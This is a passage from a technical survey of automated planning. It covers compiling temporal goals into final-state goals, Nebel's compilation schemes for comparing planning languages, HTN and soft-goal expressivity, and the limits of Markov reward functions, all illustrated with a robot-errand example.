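The new set depends only on $a$ and the old set, so a machine that reads the trajectory backward and stores only the current set is deterministic. It has at most $2^{|Q|}$ states, one for each subset of $Q$.

De Giacomo et al. combine this with a swap that replaces "yesterday" with "next" and "since" with "until" in a pure-past formula. The resulting LTLf formula is true of the reversed trajectory exactly when the original formula is true of the original trajectory. They build the alternating automaton for the swapped formula, which has linear size, and then the machine that reads backwards. Reading the reversed trajectory backwards is the same as reading the original forwards, so the result is an ordinary deterministic automaton of exponential size.

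A robot's history shows whether it "has been in the store", but whether it "will be in the office" depends on what it does next. A deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula must account for every way the trajectory might continue.

Translating an LTLf goal into the past tense first doesn't help, since the best known method can make the formula triple-exponentially longer.

### Small automata and extra actions

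Torres and Baier's *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* avoids the exponential blowup for LTLf by compiling the alternating automaton directly. This automaton has about one state per subformula. Behnke and Biundo's *X and more Parallelism* explains that when the automaton is in the state for a subformula, the trajectory from that point on must satisfy that subformula. The active states at any moment therefore correspond to the subformulas that the rest of the trajectory must satisfy.

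For the errand, the list starts with "eventually the store and then the office" and "never the kitchen". When the robot enters the store, the planner can either count this visit, which replaces the first obligation with "eventually the office", or leave the obligation open for a later visit. In the translated problem, the planner makes such choices through bookkeeping actions inserted between the robot's moves. The planning state holds a single list of obligations, whereas Baier and McIlraith's facts track every possible run of the automaton at once. A wrong choice, such as counting the wrong lit step in the ten-step goal, forces the planner to back up and try another.

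Torres and Baier's translation stays polynomial, but it makes plans longer. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues found that an average of 94.3% of the actions in its plans were bookkeeping on one set of problems. On a set of production-scheduling problems, plans with an average of 24 real actions grew to 841 actions. The extra actions are easy to remove afterwards, but the planner has to search through them first.

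Planners that translate the whole problem into one large Boolean formula, and give it to a general solver, need neither extra actions nor an exponential construction. In Behnke and Biundo's description, the formula has a variable for each subformula at each time step. One rule is that if "eventually $f$" is true at step $t$, then either $f$ is true at $t$ or "eventually $f$" is true at $t+1$. Because the formula covers all the steps, the solver can work on earlier and later ones together. Behnke and Biundo also found that an existing encoding of this type uses the same technique as Torres and Baier's translation, although its inventors derived it differently.

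### Remembering the past

Bonassi and colleagues need no extra actions for pure-past goals. They rely on an equivalence that splits "since" into a part about the current state and a part about the previous step:

$$\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi\;\equiv\;\psi\vee\bigl(\varphi\wedge\mathsf{Y}(\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi)\bigr).$$

For "once", this reduces to $\mathsf{O}\varphi\equiv\varphi\vee\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{O}\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ has been true at some point if it is true now or had been true by the previous step. A planner can therefore evaluate the whole formula from the current state and one remembered truth value for each "yesterday" or "since" in the formula, without looking at the trajectory itself.

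The errand in its past form, $\mathsf{O}(\mathit{office}\wedge\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{store})\wedge\mathsf{H}\,\neg\mathit{kitchen}$, needs three remembered facts, all about the time up to the previous step.

- $a$: the robot had been in the store.
- $b$: it had been in the office with a store visit behind it.
- $c$: it had been in the kitchen.

The goal is then a Boolean formula about one state,

$$\bigl(b\vee(\mathit{office}\wedge(a\vee\mathit{store}))\bigr)\wedge\neg(c\vee\mathit{kitchen}).$$

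Each move updates the facts using their values just before the move: $a$ becomes $a\vee\mathit{store}$, $b$ becomes $b\vee(\mathit{office}\wedge(a\vee\mathit{store}))$, and $c$ becomes $c\vee\mathit{kitchen}$. The three-move plan gives the following values.

| Step | Room | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Goal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hall | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | store | false | false | false | false |
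| 2 | hall | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | office | true | false | false | true |

The updates are the same for every action, so the translator can attach them without regression. Three facts have eight combinations, so the single exponential reappears here, but the planner generates only the combinations it reaches. Bonassi and colleagues prove that a sequence of actions solves the translated problem exactly when it solves the original one, so plans don't get longer and don't need to be edited afterward.

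An earlier version by De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), with the same main title, also covers uncertain outcomes. They compared temporal goals with ordinary reachability goals on two existing planners, Fast Downward for certain outcomes and MyND for uncertain ones, and reported that the translation added little overhead.

### What the tests measured

Bonassi and colleagues implemented their translation as Plan4Past and compared it with two others, one by Baier and McIlraith and one by Torres and Baier. They tested all three on 152 problems from four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, running an elevator, operating planetary rovers and scheduling production. The same planner, LAMA, ran on the output of each translator, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

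| Problems solved | Plan4Past | Baier and McIlraith | Torres and Baier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 problems with Torres and Baier's goals | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| 120 problems with new goals | 90 | 60 | 16 |
| Total | 122 | 80 | 48 |

The test set probably favored Plan4Past somewhat. Its developers wrote the 120 new goals in pure-past LTL and then translated them into LTLf for the competitors. They also translated Torres and Baier's goals into pure-past LTL by hand, but left out one family with many nested "until" operators because they found no easy past-tense version. Baier and McIlraith's method did better on the production problems with new goals, with eight solved against seven.

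Much of the difference came from the translators. Plan4Past translated 94.7% of the problems within ten seconds, whereas Baier and McIlraith's program translated only seven of the 21 new block-stacking problems, and LAMA solved one of those. When both programs translated a problem, LAMA usually did almost the same search. On the elevator problems, it examined an average of 1,712,076 states with Plan4Past's translation and 1,712,090 with Baier and McIlraith's, and the plans had the same average length.

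In *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals*, Bonassi and colleagues extend the method to strong and strong cyclic plans. Gerevini and Scala (2025) cover both certain and uncertain outcomes in a later version of the original paper, and find that Plan4Past performs better overall than the other approaches to LTLf goals.

Suprun and colleagues object that Plan4Past turns the temporal goal into one large reachability problem and gives heuristic planners no guidance toward the goal. Their system, TIDE, picks a promising route through the automaton and gives an ordinary planner one leg at a time. For the errand, the legs are "reach the store, avoiding the kitchen" and "reach the office, avoiding the kitchen". If a leg fails, TIDE penalizes that transition and tries another route. They present TIDE as an addition to existing methods and say it works best when splitting the problem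 helps.

Other recent work reduces the size of the translated problem description. Many translators first write out every action for every combination of objects, so "drive a truck from one place to another" becomes 100,000 actions with ten trucks and 100 places. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) presents two translations that skip this step for PDDL's trajectory constraints. On the domains of the latest International Planning Competition, they produced descriptions orders of magnitude shorter than translators that write out every action, and planning with them remained competitive.

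### Front end or search

The elevator numbers are the clearest sign that support for temporal goals can come from the front end. LAMA accepts only final-state goals. With a translator in front, it accepts every LTLf goal that the translator can handle, although its search code is unchanged. LAMA with Plan4Past therefore has a richer goal language than LAMA alone, but its search process is no more general.

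The argument depends on LAMA accepting new environments, which not every search does. A translator gives the search a different environment for every temporal goal. The controller with the four-room floor plan built in couldn't use a translator, because it has no way to take in the 11 pairs. If it accepts errands, that ability has to be part of the controller. So a process that accepts many environments needs almost nothing added to handle temporal goals, unlike one tied to a single environment.

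A planner that accepts new environments may still not work with a given translation. Plan4Past's output, for example, requires a planner that supports conditional effects and rules for derived facts. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) examines robot planners that search for a sequence of actions, sample physical details such as grasps, and then refine the plan. It finds that all existing translations conflict with this loop. Some refer to specific objects that must be known in advance, and others insert bookkeeping actions that break the loop. The paper proposes a translation intended to avoid these conflicts.

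The planner also needs a heuristic that accounts for the automaton. LAMA computes its heuristics from the problem description, so they account for an automaton that a translator adds to it, though not always well. A route planner with straight-line distance built in can also search the 11 pairs, but it would estimate a remaining distance of zero at (office, 1), where the robot hasn't been to the store and still has four moves to go.

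How much a front end can take over also depends on what counts as an efficient translation. Torres and Baier's translation has a small output, but their planner may have to find 841 actions to produce a plan of 24. Bernhard Nebel's theory of translations between planning languages counts the growth in plan length as part of a translation's overhead.

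## Compilation schemes as a yardstick of expressive power

Planning researchers have long roughly agreed on which features make a planning language more expressive, but complexity theory doesn't support their ranking. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) compares twelve planning languages. The simplest is STRIPS, in which the initial state is fully specified and every precondition is a list of facts. The other languages add features to STRIPS.

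- Negated facts in conditions, such as "the door is not locked".
- Boolean formulas in conditions.
- Conditional effects, which happen only if something was true before the action. Nebel's example is the typesetting program LaTeX. Running it always produces a document, but the citations are correct only if a bibliography file already exists.
- Incomplete states, which leave some facts unknown. An action is then possible only if its precondition holds in every state that fits the description.

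For all twelve languages, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A program can decide it using memory polynomial in the problem's size, and every other question with this property reduces to it. Bylander proved in 1994 that plain STRIPS is already this hard. The richest language is no harder, because a program can guess a plan one action at a time and has to remember only the current state description. This measure therefore does not distinguish the languages, despite their different features.

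Nebel therefore asks how concisely a language can describe environments and plans. One language is at least as expressive as another if it can describe every environment the other can without making the descriptions or the plans much longer.

### The definition

A planning problem consists of an environment $\Xi$ (a set of facts $\Sigma$ and a set of actions), a start $I$ and a goal $G$. Both $I$ and $G$ are lists of facts and negated facts. A compilation scheme turns a problem in one language into a problem in another:

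$$F(\Xi,I,G)=\bigl\langle\, f_\xi(\Xi),\;\; f_i(\Xi)\cup t_i(\Sigma,I),\;\; f_g(\Xi)\cup t_g(\Sigma,G)\,\bigr\rangle.$$

The function $f_\xi$ produces the new environment. $t_i$ and $t_g$ rewrite the start and the goal in the new notation, and $f_i$ and $f_g$ add entries for any bookkeeping facts the translation introduces. Nebel sets three conditions.

1. The translated problem has a plan exactly when the original has one.
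2. $t_i$ and $t_g$ rewrite their lists one fact at a time, in polynomial time.
3. The outputs of $f_\xi$, $f_i$ and $f_g$ are at most polynomially larger than the environment.

The functions in condition 3 may take any amount of time to compute, and may even be uncomputable, because Nebel asks whether a short translation exists, not how hard it is to find. A proof that no scheme exists is also more convincing if it covers translators with unlimited time.

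He then distinguishes three grades by how much longer the plans get. In the table, $\ell$ is the length of a plan for the original problem, $k$ and $c$ are constants, and $p$ is a polynomial.

| Grade | The translated problem has a plan of length at most |
|---|---|
| exact | $\ell+k$ |
| linear | $c\,\ell+k$ |
| polynomial | $p(\ell,\ \text{size of the problem})$ |

The environment's translation can't depend on the start or the goal. Without this restriction, a translator with unlimited time could solve the problem itself. If it found a plan, it would output a tiny problem whose start already satisfies the goal, and otherwise a tiny problem with no solution. This would work for any two languages, so all languages would count as equally expressive.

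With the restriction, one translated environment has to work for every start and goal. This also suits how people use planners, since they can do a slow translation once and reuse it for many problems in the same environment. Nebel found that allowing slow translations makes no difference among his twelve languages, because each pair has either a polynomial-time scheme or no scheme at all.

### What a scheme can remove

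Nebel classified every pair of languages. The table lists the smallest growth in plan length at which a scheme can remove each feature.

| Feature | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| negated facts | exact |
| incomplete states, if conditions contain no Boolean formulas | exact |
| conditional effects | polynomial |
| Boolean formulas, if states are complete | polynomial |
| incomplete states together with Boolean formulas | no scheme, even at polynomial growth |

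The four languages without conditional effects or Boolean formulas therefore translate into each other exactly. So do the four that have conditional effects but no Boolean formulas. If plans may grow polynomially, all twelve languages are equivalent except the two that combine Boolean formulas with incomplete states.

The last row of the table relies on an unproven but widely believed assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. If nothing is known about the state, an action with precondition $\varphi$ is possible only if $\varphi$ is true in every state. A single step can therefore depend on whether a formula is a tautology, and researchers don't expect every tautology to have a short proof.

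The translator removes negated facts by adding an opposite for each original fact. Suppose the robot can enter the office only if the door is not *locked*. The translator adds the fact *unlocked* and uses it as the precondition. Every action that adds *locked* now also deletes *unlocked*, and every action that deletes *locked* also adds *unlocked*. The initial state includes *unlocked* unless it includes *locked*, and the goal "not *locked*" becomes *unlocked*. Since the two facts are always opposites, the same sequences of actions solve the original and translated problems.

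This scheme also widens the range of goals. In the four rooms, a list of facts can't express "end in the store or the office", but with negated facts the owner can write "not *hall*, not *kitchen*". Any other set of rooms can be expressed the same way, by excluding the rest. After the translation, a plain STRIPS planner accepts all of these goals. This method relies on the robot being in exactly one room at a time. For two independent facts, such as "the lamp is on" and "the door is open", no list of facts and negated facts means "at least one of them is true".

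**Why compiling away conditional effects lengthens plans.** Consider $n$ switches, $n$ lamps and one action that sets every lamp to match its switch. Whatever the switch settings, the goal "the lamps show these settings" has a one-step plan. Suppose a scheme translated this environment into one without conditional effects, and plan length grew only linearly. Each translated problem would then have a plan of at most $c$ steps, for some fixed $c$. With $m$ actions in the new environment, there are only about $m^c$ such plans. Since $m$ is polynomial in $n$, the $2^n$ switch settings eventually outnumber the plans, so two different settings must share a plan.

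Let A and B be these settings, with some switch on in A and off in B. Without conditional effects, the shared plan adds and deletes the same facts from any start. Starting from A, it ends with that switch's lamp on, so either the plan turns the lamp on or the facts that represent "lamp on" were already there at the start. Condition 2 makes the scheme rewrite the start one fact at a time, so if those facts were there in A, they were there in B too. In both cases, the plan also ends with the lamp on when it starts from B. It therefore solves the problem "start from B and show B, but with this lamp on", which has no plan in the original environment, and this violates condition 1.

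A scheme can avoid the contradiction by allowing longer plans and replacing the copying action with a series of small actions. Some check the condition of each effect and record the result, and others then carry out the recorded effects. The recording is necessary because the original effects all happen at once, so none of them can influence the condition of another. If actions have at most $m$ conditional effects, plans become at most $3+2m$ times as long.

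Nebel shows that $c$ steps with conditional effects can check no more than a polynomial-size circuit with $7c+2$ layers. Boolean formulas of polynomial length can express more. For example, they can state that an odd number of $n$ facts are true, which polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can't test, a limit Nebel takes from a 1984 paper by Furst, Saxe and Sipser. Compiling Boolean formulas into conditional effects therefore requires longer plans. If plans may grow polynomially, extra actions can evaluate the formula from the inside out, with one action per subformula.

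Nebel uses the grades to judge how hard it is to add a feature to an existing planner. A polynomial-time scheme with linear plan growth makes this easy. If every scheme needs polynomial plan growth, the planner probably needs a significant extension, because planners at the time got stuck well before 100 steps. In 1997, Gazen and Knoblock published a translator that removed conditional effects but produced exponentially many actions. Nebel's theorem shows that no translator can avoid this exponential increase if plans may grow only linearly.

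The theorems cover translations from one planning language to another, not planners that turn the whole problem into one large Boolean formula. Such a formula may be able to encode conditional effects as concisely as unconditional ones.

### Bäckström's reductions

Christer Bäckström proposed a similar measure in 1995. His *ESP-reductions* translate a whole planning problem, including the start and the goal, in polynomial time and without changing the plan length. He used them to show that the variants of STRIPS without conditional effects or Boolean formulas are equally expressive. Nebel's schemes give the same result, since the translations in Bäckström's proofs are also compilation schemes.

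Bäckström limits the translator's time to keep it from solving the problem itself, while Nebel withholds the start and the goal for the same purpose. The time limit alone wouldn't distinguish any of the twelve languages, because PSPACE-complete problems always reduce to each other in polynomial time. Any distinction must come from Bäckström's requirement that plans keep their length. Nebel finds this requirement too strict, since a user might accept slightly longer plans. He objects to the time limit too, because a language may be able to restate something concisely even if finding the restatement takes long. He also sees severe technical problems in using ESP-reductions to prove that one language is *not* as expressive as another.

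### Applying the measure to temporal goals

Nebel's goals are lists of facts and negated facts. He notes that he could have allowed Boolean formulas, but kept to lists to keep the comparison with the simpler languages fair. He doesn't discuss temporal goals, so the conclusions below follow from his definitions but are not his.

By his definitions, the translators that turn a temporal goal into a goal state are not compilation schemes, because they produce a different environment for every goal, and $f_\xi$ must not depend on the goal.

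A scheme for temporal goals is still possible. The translator could add to the environment blank slots, actions that write any formula up to a certain length into them, and bookkeeping actions that track progress on the written formula. The translated goal would be a list of facts requiring that the slots contain the owner's formula and that the tracking ended in success. Every successful plan would have to begin by writing the right formula, and the same environment would serve all goals up to that length. But plans would grow polynomially, and $t_g$ would have to accept a formula, which goes beyond condition 2.

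A looser and more natural definition lets the environment's translation depend on the goal but not on the start. The translator still can't just solve the problem, because the answer may be different for each of exponentially many starts. Nebel's circuit argument still applies. Suppose an environment has $n$ facts and no actions, and the goal is "an odd number of these facts are true". The empty plan succeeds from half of the starts. If a translation with linear growth in plan length replaced this goal with a list of facts, a fixed number of steps with conditional effects would have to test for an odd number however large $n$ is, which they can't do.

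By this measure, Boolean goals are more expressive than lists, and so are LTLf goals, which include Boolean goals. But if the target language allows Boolean preconditions, one extra action, "finish", is enough to compile a Boolean goal into a list. Its precondition is the goal formula, and the new goal is to have performed it.

With the relaxed definition, it is possible to grade the translations of temporal goals.

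| Translation | Goals | Size of the new environment | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and McIlraith | LTLf | exponential in the worst case | unchanged |
| Torres and Baier | LTLf | polynomial | polynomial growth |
| Bonassi and colleagues | pure-past LTL | polynomial | unchanged |

The translation by Bonassi and colleagues relies on conditional effects, though, and removing those with Nebel's scheme would make the plans longer again.

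### Comparing sets of plans

A compilation scheme guarantees that the translated problem has a plan whenever the original does, but the two problems may have quite different plans. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) compare planning languages by the plans themselves in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*. They treat each action as a letter and each plan as a word, so all the plans for a problem form a set of words, called a formal language. They then examine which formal languages each planning language can produce.

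Finite automata can accept some sets of action sequences that are not the set of plans for any plain STRIPS problem. In STRIPS, performing an action twice in a row has the same result as performing it once, because the second time it adds and deletes the same facts. If pressing a button twice achieves the goal, pressing it once does too, so no STRIPS problem has "press at least twice" as its set of plans.

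STRIPS also can't produce the set of all orders of three actions $a$, $b$ and $c$ except $abc$. If $acb$, $bac$, $bca$, $cab$ and $cba$ all work, each action can come first or right after either of the others, so $a$ doesn't delete anything $b$ needs, and neither $a$ nor $b$ deletes anything $c$ needs. Each action also comes last in some plan, so none deletes a fact in the goal. Therefore $abc$ works as well.

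With conditional effects, the sets of plans are exactly the regular languages, which are the sets that finite automata accept. Every set of plans is regular because the states of the environment already form a finite automaton that reads actions. To show that every regular language is a set of plans, Höller and colleagues represent each automaton state by a fact and give each action one conditional effect per automaton state. For example, suppose a button switches a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. If the lamp starts off, the goal "the lamp is off" requires an even number of presses.

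Nebel had considered an earlier comparison of plan sets by Erol and colleagues and concluded that it couldn't distinguish his twelve languages. The version by Höller and colleagues does distinguish STRIPS with conditional effects from STRIPS without them. They don't allow a translator to rename actions, and they point out that several of their classes would otherwise coincide. If renaming were allowed, a translator could split "press" into "press when on" and "press when off", which need no conditional effects, and rename both to "press" afterwards.

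Höller and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how much longer a problem description becomes, which makes it less practical than compilation. But it can compare languages that don't compile into each other at all, and it places each one on a fixed scale, the Chomsky hierarchy of formal languages, whereas compilation schemes give only relative results.

*On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL* (Lin and Bercher, 2022) applies the same approach to planning with temporal constraints and compares the resulting sets of plans with star-free languages, among others. For STRIPS with LTLf goals, a short argument shows that these sets of plans are exactly the star-free languages. In plain STRIPS, a fact is true if the last action that affected it added it, or if no action has affected it and it was true at the start. First-order logic can express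 this condition on a sequence of actions, so it can restate any LTLf goal about the states as a condition on the actions. The sets of action sequences definable in first-order logic are the star-free languages. Conversely, suppose each action adds a fact of its own and deletes those of all other actions. The state then shows which action came last, so an LTLf goal can require any star-free pattern of actions.

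LTLf goals therefore give a planner for plain STRIPS new sets of plans, and LDLf goals give it more, because they can also require that something happen an even number of times. A planner that supports conditional effects gains none from either. Its environment has finitely many states and a finite automaton can check the goal, so the set of plans is regular, and conditional effects can already produce every regular set with an ordinary list of facts as the goal. Doing so requires changing the environment's description, which may become much longer.

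### Tasks as goals

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning can express sets of plans that are not regular. In an HTN problem, the user specifies a task and methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones until only actions remain. The plan may contain only actions that result from this process, and they must be executable in the environment.

HTN planning can express the goal "visit the store exactly as often as the office", which LDLf cannot express. The owner defines a task called *rounds* with two methods. One breaks it into four actions (enter the store, leave the store, enter the office, leave the office), and the other breaks it into the same four actions plus another *rounds*. If the methods don't fix any order, the robot can visit the store three times and then the office three times, or alternate, but it always visits both equally often.

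In 2014, Höller and colleagues had already shown that if every method puts its subtasks in a complete order, HTN problems produce exactly the context-free languages, which are the sets that grammars with nested phrases generate. With partial orders, HTN problems can produce sets of plans that no such grammar generates, even if actions have no preconditions or effects. The extra power makes planning harder. No program can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists, so no computable translation into STRIPS can work for all of them.

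Lauer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* that the difficulty disappears if methods impose no order, as in the example above. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for STRIPS. Their proof uses the fact that without an order, the task hierarchy only restricts how often each action occurs. They express these restrictions first as a grammar, then as formulas about sums, and finally as counters that actions raise or lower and whose final values the goal constrains.

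The rest of the proof bounds the length of plans. Lauer and colleagues take a plan and cut out the loops, which are stretches that return the environment to an earlier state, ignoring the counters. They put back only the loops needed to visit every state that the original plan visited. The result is at most exponentially long, and every loop left out can still be inserted somewhere in it. A system of linear equations then determines how often to repeat each loop, and if it is solvable, it has a solution with at most exponentially large numbers. So if there is a plan, there is one of at most exponential length, and the counters never need more than polynomial memory.

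Unordered HTN planning is thus exactly as hard as STRIPS, but Lauer and colleagues show that it can express sets of plans that STRIPS can't. They explain that equal complexity guarantees only that for each HTN problem there is a STRIPS problem that has a plan exactly when the HTN problem does. Someone modeling a real task would naturally want a description that captures all of its plans, especially if they prefer some plans to others, because a translation that preserves only the existence of a plan may lose the best one.

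## Preferences, soft constraints and reward functions

The office goal and the errand divide trajectories into successes and failures. The robot's third goal adds to the errand a preference for ending in the hall, which makes a successful trajectory better but isn't required for success. To express this preference, the user has to rank trajectories, usually by assigning them numbers.

### Soft goals in planning

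A plan must achieve its hard goals. A soft goal improves a plan without being compulsory, and its weight is the most that the user would pay for it. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, take a STRIPS problem in which every action has a cost of zero or more and every soft goal $p$ has a weight $u(p)>0$. The utility of a plan $\pi$ with total cost $c(\pi)$ is

$$u(\pi)=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{soft goals true at the end}}u(p)\;-\;c(\pi).$$

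The best plan achieves all the hard goals and has the highest utility.

PDDL3 lets users write the same thing as penalties. The user names each preference and gives the planner a quantity to minimize, in which an "is-violated" term adds a penalty for each preference the plan fails to meet. For the third goal, this quantity could be the total cost plus 2 × is-violated(*ends in the hall*). A preference can also concern the whole trajectory, such as "preferably never enter the kitchen".

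Planning with soft goals seems to involve two linked problems, choosing which goals to pursue and achieving them at low action cost. Researchers wrote special search algorithms and heuristics for this, and the International Planning Competition gave these planners their own track. Keyder and Geffner proved that a planner needs only to handle action costs, using a construction that adds four things to the problem.

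1. A free action, *end*, separates the plan proper from the bookkeeping. The original actions are possible only before it, and the new ones below only after it.
2. Each soft goal $p$ gets a new hard goal, "$p$ is settled".
3. The action *collect(p)* settles $p$ for free, but only if $p$ is true.
4. The action *forgo(p)* settles $p$ at a cost of $u(p)$, and only if $p$ is false.

Both *collect(p)* and *forgo(p)* delete the fact "$p$ is still open", which they also require and which no action restores. A plan for the new problem $\pi'$ therefore consists of a plan $\pi$ for the old one, then *end*, then exactly one of the two actions for each soft goal. Its cost is

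$$c(\pi')=c(\pi)+\sum_{p\ \text{false}}u(p)=\sum_{\text{all }p}u(p)-u(\pi).$$

The total utility of all soft goals, achieved or not, is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan for the new problem contains the plan with the highest utility for the original one.

For the robot, the hard goal is the fact "errand done" from the automaton, and the only soft goal is *hall*. Let each move cost 1 and the preference be worth 2.

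| Plan | Utility | Cost after translation |
|---|---|---|
| store, hall, office | $0-3=-3$ | $3+2$ (forgo) $=5$ |
| store, hall, office, hall | $2-4=-2$ | $4+0$ (collect) $=4$ |

The fourth move is worth making because it avoids a penalty larger than the cost of the move. If the preference were worth only 0.5, the short plan would cost 3.5 and the long one would still cost 4, so the robot should stop in the office.

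The translation adds one action per soft goal to every plan, plus *end*. By Nebel's grades this is polynomial growth, because the number of soft goals isn't a fixed constant. The translation also creates duplicate plans, since with ten soft goals the *collect* and *forgo* actions can come in 3,628,800 equally good orders. Keyder and Geffner therefore make the planner settle the soft goals in one fixed order.

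They tested the translation on the 180 problems of the competition's 2008 track for optimal planning with soft goals. Gamer, which won that track, had solved 71. An ordinary planner for action costs, HSP$^*_0$, solved 78 after translation. Another planner, Mips-XXL, solved 50 of the translated problems, slightly fewer than the 55 its soft-goal version solved in their original form. In a second test, of planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing optimal ones, LAMA found the best plan on 97 of 110 translated problems, against 34 for the strongest special-purpose planner.

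Benton, Do and Kambhampati had reported the opposite in 2009, when a planner with built-in support for soft goals beat a cost-based one on translated problems. Keyder and Geffner attributed this partly to the missing fixed order and partly to a cost heuristic so uninformative that it led the planner to forgo every soft goal. Any plan that achieves the hard goals can be completed by collecting the soft goals that happen to be true and forgoing the rest, so a planner that is poor at reducing costs can ignore the soft goals and still return a valid plan.

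Weights can also apply to formulas, which matters when soft goals interact. Suppose the owner wants tea or coffee in the office and gains nothing more from having both. Two separate soft goals worth 5 each would give a utility of 10 for both, but one soft goal "tea or coffee" gives 5. Free actions placed after *end* check the formula and record the result as a new fact. A penalty of 10 for leaving the door open and the lamp on can likewise become a reward of 10 for "door shut or lamp off". This adds 10 to the utility of every plan and leaves the ranking unchanged.

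A translator can handle preferences about trajectories by first turning each one into a fact about the final state, using one of the methods for temporal goals, and then treating that fact as a soft goal. Percassi and Gerevini's *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* gives a direct translation for the full set of PDDL3's trajectory preferences.

### Rewards and what they leave out

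In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, and after each step it receives a number, the reward. Usually the reward is Markov, so it depends only on the latest step: the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the expected total,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Each policy gets a number, so a reward function ranks all policies, including the bad ones.

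Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. Markov rewards capture many tasks of each type, but not all of them. The paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

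We can adapt one of their counterexamples to the robot's building. If the store and the kitchen are locked, the robot can only go back and forth between the hall and the office. It starts in the hall and carries a lamp, which it can light or put out before each move. The owner wants the lamp lit when the robot leaves one room and unlit when it leaves the other, and doesn't care which is which. Let the rewards be $a$ for leaving the hall with the lamp lit and $b$ with it unlit, and $c$ and $d$ for leaving the office with the lamp lit and unlit. The values of the four deterministic policies, multiplied by $1-\gamma^2$, are as follows.

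| On leaving the hall | On leaving the office | Acceptable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit | unlit | yes | $a+\gamma d$ |
| unlit | lit | yes | $b+\gamma c$ |
| lit | lit | no | $a+\gamma c$ |
| unlit | unlit | no | $b+\gamma d$ |

The first policy must beat the third, which requires $d>c$, and the second must beat the fourth, which requires $c>d$. No choice of rewards satisfies both conditions, because a Markov reward assigns a value to each room's lamp setting separately, while the owner cares about the combination.

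*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general condition that a set of policies must meet to be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. Each state must have a set of allowed actions, and the optimal policies must be exactly those that take only allowed actions. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition, because if always going north and always going south are both optimal, then so is going north in some states and south in others. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

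The lamp's owner could avoid the problem with a reward that depends on the previous move. A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that outputs rewards as it reads the trajectory. For the lamp, its state records the last setting, and it outputs 1 whenever the new setting is different. The two acceptable policies then get a reward of 0 on the first move and 1 on every later move, so each has a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9 with $\gamma=0.9$. The other two policies have a value of 0.

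The automaton for the errand becomes a reward machine if it gives a reward of 1 on the change from "waiting for the office" to "done". The reward comes on the third move of the shortest plan, so with $\gamma=0.9$ that plan has a value of 0.81. A plan that starts with a trip to the office and back takes two more moves and has a value of 0.66. The discount adds a preference for speed that isn't part of the errand.

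### What rewards require of preferences

The lamp owner's ranking isn't unreasonable, which raises the question of which rankings a Markov reward can represent. Bowling and colleagues answer it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They treat goals as preferences over outcomes, including uncertain ones, where an outcome is a stretch of history. Roughly, one policy is better than another if the histories it produces are preferable over a long enough period. Under these assumptions, a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

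- *Completeness*: of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, then a gamble on A with a small enough risk of C is still better than B.
- *Independence*: mixing two outcomes with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
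- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two outcomes shrinks the difference between them by the discount.

The first four guarantee a utility $U$ such that a gamble is worth its average utility. Write $x\cdot A$ for the outcome that starts with step $x$ and continues with A. The fifth axiom then requires

$$U(x\cdot A)-U(x\cdot B)=\gamma\,\bigl(U(A)-U(B)\bigr).$$

Therefore $U(x\cdot A)-\gamma U(A)$ is the same for every $A$. This number is the reward for step $x$, and adding up the discounted rewards gives $U$. The lamp owner prefers an unlit lamp next after leaving the hall with the lamp lit, and a lit one after leaving it unlit. This violates the axiom because the first step reverses the preference, while multiplying by $\gamma$ can shrink a preference but not reverse it.

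Continuity fails for some ordinary rules too. If an owner would not accept even the smallest risk of a kitchen visit in return for a faster errand, no reward function represents the owner's preferences exactly. More generally, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards cannot encode goals with incomparable outcomes (neither is better, and they aren't equally good) or incommensurable values (no amount of one makes up for a loss of the other).

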